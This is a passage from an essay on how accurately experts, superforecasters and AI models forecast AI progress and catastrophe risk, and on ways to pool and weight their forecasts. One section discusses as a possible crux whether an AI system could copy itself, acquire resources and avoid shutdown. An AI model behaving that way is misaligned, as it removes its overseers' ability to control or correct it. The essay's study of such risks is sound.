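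So the AI researchers' median forecasts were more than 20 years too late. The second survey's estimate was a few years later than the first's, even though AI systems had improved a great deal in between, but the surveys may have calculated their averages differently. Most of these researchers, whom the public would most naturally ask, had never tried to solve a problem of this kind, and few mathematicians who had tried knew how AI systems were improving.

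The LEAP experts came closer, and some of their caution had nothing to do with AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises their reasons. Many who gave low forecasts noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts such problems need. Those who gave high forecasts pointed to rapid gains on mathematics tests and to a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

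Good forecasters use base-rate arguments like this one, but here it was misleading. One solution in 25 years is a fair measure of what human mathematicians had achieved without much help from AI, but it is weak evidence of what AI systems that improve every few months can do. Anyone using that base rate needed to ask whether its cause was about to change, and the mathematics tests were evidence that it was.

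Computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the LEAP question, and answers varied much more within these groups than between them. A quarter of the experts put the chance of success by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. If the organisers count the recent proofs, the first quarter will have Brier scores of 0.5 or better and the second will have scores of 1.62 or worse.

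Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this progress, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast pure fantasy. Schmidt deserves credit, although one well-known correct forecast is weak evidence of skill.

### Correlated questions

The misses on AI are mostly in the same direction, but outcomes on AI questions tend to move together, so each miss shouldn't count as new evidence that superforecasters and other cautious forecasters misunderstand the subject. When developers find a better way to train language models, scores rise in mathematics, programming and reading at once. Epoch AI notes that performance on its five benchmarks is quite strongly correlated, perhaps because all of them partly measure the same underlying ability. Someone who failed to foresee the improvement will be wrong about all these scores because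 of a single mistake.

The formula used earlier for people who share sources, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), works for questions too. Suppose that the errors on the four AI questions from 2022 had a correlation of 0.7. The four were then worth

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 1.3

independent questions. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps. With a hundred questions the figure is still only 1.4, so a long record of forecasts about AI benchmarks in a single period can be little better than a record of one or two. The earlier table, in which 100 questions gave a very reliable record, assumed that luck would average out from one question to the next.

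It is possible to work out roughly how much this matters for comparing the two groups. The experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A person who had thought the two groups' views of AI equally likely to be right should then favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. The typical ratio for a single question is 2.8, however, and 1.3 questions' worth of evidence gives only

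2.8^1.3 ≈ 4

or 4 to 1. That still favours the experts, but it is the strength of evidence one might get from a single informative test.

### Skill or a standing lean

A forecaster can be right about AI progress because she understands AI, or because she always expects technology to move fast and it happened to do so in the last few years. Suppose the consensus forecast for a test score is 40%, and she always adds 20 points to the consensus. Her forecast will be closer than the consensus whenever the true score is above 50%, even if she knows nothing about the test. In general, a forecaster who always adds the same amount will beat the consensus whenever the true score exceeds it by more than half that amount.

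This helps to explain the AI Digest result. The FrontierMath score was only 0.7 points above the median forecast, so any forecast more than 1.4 points above the median was less accurate than the median itself. The survey's participants already expected rapid progress, and those who expected even faster progress than the rest were no more accurate for it. Among the more cautious LEAP forecasters, expecting faster progress than the rest would have improved accuracy a great deal.

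The 2022 figures look very much like a general difference in how fast experts and superforecasters expected AI to progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds on all four milestones by 3.4 gives probabilities of 26%, 21%, 46% and 7%, each within five points of the experts' actual figures of 21%, 25%, 44% and 9%. The experts showed little extra insight into which of the four milestones was most likely.

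The experts may have had good reasons to expect the whole field to speed up, such as familiarity with how performance rises with computing power, and that would count as skill. The forecasts alone can't show whether they had such reasons or expected rapid change out of habit, because either would shift every answer in the same direction. To tell the two apart, we need questions on which expecting rapid change was a mistake.

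Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted how much hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, in millions of tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

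On climate, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. The experts' optimism about technology made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

The comparison is imperfect, because someone can reasonably expect rapid progress in software and slow progress in hydrogen. Companies can copy a better AI model to thousands of computers in a day, while a hydrogen plant takes years to build. But the experts in the tournament do not seem to have distinguished sharply enough between the two.

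People who expected AI to have large effects on society by now, good or bad, have also been wrong. The AI Digest participants expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem to reach 2%, more than three times the true figure. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and fears about safety would get the public's attention. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Someone who correctly predicted rapid progress on benchmarks would have been wrong to infer that the rest of the world would change rapidly too.

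These mixed results suggest a way to check a researcher's record on AI. If all her successful predictions are that something will happen sooner than people think, they may amount to one good guess. Her record is more impressive if she also correctly predicted that some things would go slowly. For example, a general tendency to expect fast or slow change can't explain the success of someone who predicted in early 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics, that unemployment would hardly change, and that most voters would still be worrying about something else.

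## Does short-run accuracy carry over to catastrophe?

Some people forecast very well on questions that resolve within a year or two, but it is unclear whether their skill extends to AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament is the best test so far, because the same people predicted both near-term events, some of which have since resolved, and disasters as late as 2100.

### Estimates of catastrophe by group

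The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median forecasts in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
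| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Their estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100, so the groups disagree partly about how soon the danger will come.

Superforecasters and experts disagree even more about what very capable AI would do. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to imagine that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world just as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which may be a reason for them to raise their risk estimates. But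 even when they assumed such systems would arrive, their median estimate stayed well below the experts'.

Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000 among the major risks to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though one group's estimates of AI risk were low.

The experts may not represent their field. In the tournament, 42% of all experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, so some experts probably held that view before they became experts.

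More recently, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel, LEAP, about a catastrophe of the same size. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
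|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The overall figure of 5% by 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The two projects recruited different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts when LEAP asked about a less extreme harm, whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Comparing estimates therefore requires checking how each study defines the harm. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, a "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within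 five years. That figure is not comparable to LEAP's 0.3%, which refers to a very different event.

### Four months of debate

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that written threads could handle such complex topics. Another said feedback on his forecasts often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

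Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, as we would expect if people look for evidence that suits them when they run little risk of embarrassment. However, someone who reasons honestly and thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses humans would make the same forecasts. Sceptics' long-range forecasts can't be tested soon either.

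### Short-run accuracy and worry about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The people who forecast best in this tournament were not noticeably less worried about AI risk than those who forecast worst. This weakens a common argument for dismissing the risk, that the best forecasters aren't worried about it. Superforecasters did give low estimates, but they earned their title in earlier tournaments.

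AI models provide a second example of forecasters with good short-run records giving very different estimates of the risk. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. In September the institute asked four leading models about an AI catastrophe, and their median forecast was 12.3% by 2100, almost six times superforecasters' 2022 forecast. The difference may come from four more years of AI progress, or from opinions in the models' training text.

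The null result from the tournament has limits, one of which is statistical. If the institute had scores for all 169 participants, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.15 to be significant. The 38 questions also measured skill imperfectly, because outcomes on related questions tend to move together. Suppose that they were worth about seven independent questions. The earlier formula then gives a reliability of 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would appear as

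0.2 × √0.5 = 0.14

The result therefore makes a strong relationship unlikely, but it could easily miss one as strong as the typical link between intelligence and accuracy.

The institute's study also can't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging catastrophe. It measured how high people's risk estimates were, since nobody knows how accurate they were. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 1%. Skilled forecasters might give figures close to 1%, while unskilled ones scatter widely above and below. Skill would then help a great deal, yet its correlation with the size of people's estimates could be zero. It would be useful to know whether the most accurate forecasters agreed with each other more than the least accurate did. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, but wide disagreement would suggest that their skill didn't help much on this question.

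### How little the outcome will reveal

Even the passing of 2100 without an extinction would hardly settle the argument between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. By the method used earlier to compare the two groups on AI milestones, the ratio in favour of the superforecasters would be

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) = 1.027

Someone who had considered the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. A ratio of 20 to 1 is a reasonable standard for fairly strong evidence. The number of independent questions needed to reach it is

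ln 20 / ln 1.027 ≈ 112

The groups would have to give these same probabilities for 112 unrelated disasters, none of which happened. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, the forecasts are further apart, so 28 such questions would be enough. But there is only one AI catastrophe question for this century. The first deadline, in 2030, will be even less informative, because if it passes without a catastrophe, the ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only 1.003.

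A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity by 2100 would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by 12 to 2.13, or 5.6 to 1. But this evidence would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

Smaller disasters would give earlier evidence, but they can't easily show whether experts or superforecasters are right, because the two groups give similar odds for an event with 50 deaths. Extrapolating from small harms to large ones is also hard. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* considers using the number of deaths from AI so far to estimate the risk of extinction. The estimate would probably be tiny, but it would apply to today's systems, whereas people are worried about future ones.

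### Forecasts over 25 years

Part of the evidence that short-run skill carries over comes from Tetlock's study of political experts. Experts who were better calibrated on short-term questions also tended to be better calibrated on long-term ones, with a correlation of 0.53. This means that if two experts were picked at random, the one with better short-term calibration would also have better long-term calibration about 68% of the time. But most of the study's questions were about events no more than five years away.

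A few studies have scored longer-range forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and how likely national borders were to change.

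Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise had not helped in the short run. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) summarises the same study as showing that experts beat simple base rates on some questions even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate over that period than over two years or less.

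These results suggest that some things can be foreseen decades ahead. They also suggest checking whether expertise improves short-range forecasts before trusting it for long-range ones. On AI, the experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the progress that occurred, but they may have done so because they expected rapid change in general.

The study is still a weak basis for conclusions about AI catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give forecasters a fair chance. They also required between 5% and 25% of cases to change over 25 years, so that there were enough events to score. They acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale, poor measures of expertise and little time for forecasters to think.

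Their results also depended on how history turned out. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. This is a problem for judging forecasters by one rare event, because a single accident can reverse the ranking.

There is little other evidence, partly because few past long-range forecasts can be scored. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the charity Open Philanthropy, notes that vague wording often makes it impossible to tell whether an old prediction came true.

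Long-range forecasts also require a calculation that short ones don't. If the chance of a disaster is f in each period, the chance of at least one in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% in each of the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 should give about 7% for the whole period. A forecaster could judge next year's risk very well and still give a bad answer for the century because she never did this calculation.

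### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even the best forecasters have nothing to base estimates of this risk on. They think a probability should carry authority only if it comes from a sound method, and they consider three possible methods.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

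Another way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. The future of AI depends on technical discoveries and political decisions, and there is no comparable theory for these.

The last option is to rely on a forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations for these estimates and found speculation that anyone might engage in. For example, some forecasters imagined AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Training in forecasting can help people use evidence better, but it can't make up for a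 lack of evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is not a good reason to trust her predictions about AI extinction. They give the example of someone who is excellent at predicting elections and announces that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe her, because nothing about elections suggests that her skill extends to aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as unlike anything in a forecaster's record.

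Errors about very unlikely events are also hard to detect from a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she may overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

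They suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Election results would soon expose a bias among election forecasters, but nothing will expose this bias among people who study AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments justifying policy with numbers that forecasters can't explain. They argue that restricting the release of AI models, for example, would disadvantage people who could have used them, and that in a democracy the government owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They do not object to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own purposes.

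### Replies to the sceptical case

The figure of a trillion overstates the problem, because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 80,000 forecasts are enough, or about 800 if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. That is still a lot, but a research institute could ask hundreds of questions about rare events and find out who habitually overestimates their likelihood. The results would not show whether AI resembles those events, so the objection about aliens would remain.

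The argument about bias fits the experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism, much better than the superforecasters in the tournament, who had fewer links and gave very low estimates. There is also pressure in the other direction, since a professor or an AI company may benefit from dismissing the danger.

A different reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgment. A minister who rejects a safety rule because the evidence is too speculative is acting on a view about the risk, even if she never puts a number on it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is a good argument when the forecasts are about progress, but a weaker one when they are about extinction, because the outcome reveals so little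 about who judged the risk well.

Some decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Similarly, a safety measure that is worthwhile at a 0.38% risk is also worthwhile at 3%. A more burdensome measure, such as a long ban on new models, could be worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends additional tools for describing uncertainty that don't require probabilities.

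Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat any of these numbers as a measurement. Those reasons don't show that the risk is small, because if past cases and theories can't support an estimate of 10%, they can't support one of 0.01% either.

### Where worried and sceptical forecasters agree

The 2023 project tried to find out why the estimates differ so much. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Some of the worried group also had strong public forecasting records, so the disagreement was not simply between good forecasters and bad ones.

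The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity could not recover for at least a million years. The two groups were much closer on several other questions. The table gives the median answers that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
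| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Severe harm here includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in people's well-being. The sceptics thought such harm almost as likely as the worried group did, but expected the danger to be spread over centuries. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most mental work. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become far more capable than humans in every way, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

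Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, mainly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments, and none raised them. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out that spring. One did cite a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived.

### Findings that would change their minds

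Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, mostly about events before 2030. For each of the most promising, forecasters estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did.

One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said such a finding would make them more worried. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without one. On average, though, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

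It may seem odd that such a dramatic finding would matter so little. The reason is that people allow for possible news in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried participant who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her expected estimate is still

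0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The event would change her mind a lot, but she doesn't expect it to happen. Most of the time she would end up slightly more worried than before.

The groups were also waiting for different evidence. Sceptics cared most about lethal new technologies and AI systems that tried to gain power, while the worried group cared most about progress in aligning AI. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from AI's economic effects or from most advances in its abilities. This limits what we can learn about it from forecasts of benchmarks and company revenue.

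For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to respond to new evidence. But it also means that when ten members of a group change their estimates, some may be following the others.

The two groups may also have differed in personality. The Forecasting Research Institute says in a summary of the project that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. The project didn't measure either trait, and neither would show which group was right.

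### Predicting other people's forecasts

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030 because the outcomes are far away. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Those who predicted these medians most closely earned the highest scores, so the scores measure intersubjective accuracy.

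Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that careful people who can't consult each other will tend to reach similar answers, and that the true answer is the one they are most likely to share. Someone who wants to predict their answers should therefore work hard on the question herself. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against outcomes in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies.

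People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The table compares the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

If intersubjective accuracy correlates with accuracy about the distant future, as it does with accuracy in ordinary tournaments, the result is evidence that the risk is low. But the best fifth included only five AI experts and 16 superforecasters, and Hadshar cautions that there is too little evidence to say whether the method works for long-range questions.

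One objection to scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts is that it rewards conformity. Someone who sees a danger that most people underestimate will score well only if she also knows how much they underestimate it. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

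The method can also favour low estimates if it scores errors in percentage points. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. Suppose the median forecast is 0.38% and two people each guess that it equals their own estimate. If one says 0.001% and the other says 10%, their guesses are off by about 0.4 and 9.6 percentage points. No guess below the median can be off by more than 0.38 points. The worried person would therefore look much less skilled, even though both made the same mistake, and even if the true risk was 10%.

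Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that participants in future tournaments can predict each other's answers by repeating the 2022 medians, which are now public, without thinking about AI.

Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to mistake for predictions about the world. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as does the earlier comparison with company leaders. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording to say experts expected 23% of the panel to choose that description.

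The two can be very different. Suppose that one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so rapid that 90% of the panel will recognise it, and that otherwise only 5% will choose "rapid". Her expected share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 22% of the panel to exaggerate it. Both answer 22%, although the first sees a one-in-five chance of rapid progress and the second sees none. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree with a statement. That can be scored as an ordinary yes-or-no forecast, but the outcome still depends on the panel's opinion.

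## How to weight different voices

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament never agreed about AI, but a government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure may still need a single estimate of the risk. It could adopt one group's figure. Or it could pool the forecasts, combining several people's probabilities into one and giving more weight to the people it trusts most.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

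The simplest way to combine people's judgments is to weight them equally. Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that people's errors partly cancel out, so the average judgment tends to be more accurate than that of a randomly chosen member of the group and may be more accurate than every member's.

There are two common ways to average probabilities from different people. One is to add them up and divide by the number of people. The other is to take the geometric mean of their odds and convert the result back into a probability. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. For two people, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their odds.

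Hadshar gives the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The plain average is 1.7%. The odds are 0.0309 and 0.00381, so their geometric mean is

√(0.0309 × 0.00381) = 0.0109

which is a probability of 1.1%. The table also covers the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, whose final medians were 20% and 0.12%. The lower rows give one group twice as much weight as the other.

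| Weights | 3% and 0.38%: average | 3% and 0.38%: mean of odds | 20% and 0.12%: average | 20% and 0.12%: mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7% | 1.1% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Double for the higher estimate | 2.1% | 1.5% | 13% | 4.0% |
| Double for the lower estimate | 1.3% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

With the 2022 figures, none of these choices matters much. With the 2023 figures, switching between the two rules changes the equal-weight result by a factor of six, while doubling a group's weight changes it by at most a factor of 2.4. People who argue about whose opinion should count for more may be overlooking the choice of rule, which has a larger effect in the 2023 figures.

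Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one group understands the situation, the other doesn't, and we can't tell which. If each group has a 50% chance of being right, the risk is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10%. Averaging the odds makes sense if both groups are reading the same evidence with some random error. They are then like two people guessing the size of a distant crowd, who are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low.

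The 2023 dispute looks more like a clash between two worldviews, since the groups disagreed about how AI would develop and eight weeks of evidence hardly changed their views. That favours averaging the probabilities, but it doesn't justify giving each worldview a 50% chance of being right. Someone who gives the worried group a 10% chance of being right should put the risk at about 2%.

One extreme opinion can dominate either the average or the geometric mean of odds. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth person says 90%, the average is 9%, but the geometric mean is 0.25%. If the sceptics in the 2023 project had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the average would have stayed at 10%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%. Hardly anyone can reliably tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, so it is unwise to let that difference determine the result. When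 the two methods disagree this much, it is better to report both.

### Weights from test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst already knows the answers or soon will. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Each expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being at or below. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall outside the range from their lowest value to their highest about one time in ten.

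Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. If the answers fall evenly above and below the middle value, an expert whose ranges miss the truth on two of ten test questions scores 0.83, one who misses four scores 0.10, and one who misses six scores 0.002. Experts also get a score for informativeness, which is higher when their ranges are narrower, so they can't do well by giving very wide ranges. Hanea and Nane describe how the two scores combine into a weight in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and warn that the method is fairly demanding to use.

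Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate on the test questions.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. It did better mainly because its ranges were narrower, and its statistical accuracy was slightly worse. To test whether luck could explain the differences between experts, they also randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed far more than the shuffled ones, so some people are better at judging how much they know.

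However, most of the improvement in the experts' best guesses came from combining their full ranges rather than from the weights. The usual shortcut, averaging everyone's middle values, typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted combination of the ranges and 1.65 times as large as the weighted combination. The weights contributed only a further factor of 1.65/1.46, or 1.13. In the salmonella example, the true number was 200 and the average of the middle values was 533, while combining the full ranges gave an answer close to 200 with or without weights. Someone who asks AI experts about a quantity, such as the number of serious AI accidents next year, may gain more by asking for ranges than by working out whom to trust most.

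Public bodies have used the classical model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions, to assess volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety and food-borne disease. An AI panel could answer test questions about benchmark scores or company revenue, which would expose overconfident members. But Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, relay other researchers' warning that such weights can rely too heavily on a few people, and that this does most harm when the test questions differ from the ones that matter. The warning applies to AI risk because no available test question closely resembles an AI catastrophe.

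### Weights for improving the group

Budescu and Chen's method compares the accuracy of a group's average forecast with and without each person. Anyone who made the average more accurate gets a weight in proportion to the improvement, and everyone else gets none.

If two people give an event a 10% chance and a third gives it 70%, the average is 30%, or 10% without the third person. Her forecast should improve the average whenever the true probability is above 20%, the midpoint between those two averages. If the true probability is 25%, her forecast is much too high, but including it still helps because the other two are too low. In the same way, an alarmist could improve a complacent panel on AI risk, and a sceptic who underestimates the danger could improve an alarmed one.

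Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give identical answers. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, which then dominates the average just because they repeat it. The remaining forecaster may know something the others don't.

Budescu and Chen tested their weights on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. Of the 1,233 volunteers, they used the 420 who had answered at least ten questions. On their scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 75.

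| Pooling rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights for the 220 people with positive contributions | 86.5 |
| Equal weights for all 420 | 83.7 |
| Weights from past accuracy, best 220 | 80.1 |
| Weights from past accuracy, all 420 | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between equal weights and a perfect score. They beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) then applied them to a geopolitical tournament that lasted several years.

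Weights based on past accuracy did worse than equal weights, which is surprising because past accuracy predicts future accuracy well. Budescu and Chen's explanation is that most people do well on easy questions and badly on surprising ones, so ordinary scores don't show who knew something the others missed. They still think past accuracy is the best guide for choosing a single expert. A government appointing one adviser should therefore look at each candidate's record, but a government assembling a panel should also consider how each candidate differs from the members it already has.

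Budescu and Chen's second study used professional economists' forecasts of European inflation and economic growth. Contribution weights improved the inflation forecasts by about 7%, and an equal average of the six best contributors did even better. For growth, neither equal weights nor contribution weights beat spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The economists knew little about future growth, and weighting can't supply knowledge that a panel lacks. If nobody has any insight into AI catastrophe, the choice of weights won't improve those forecasts either.

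### The surprisingly popular answer

Cooke's weights and contribution weights require known outcomes. In 2017 the psychologist Drazen Prelec and his colleagues published a rule that doesn't. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

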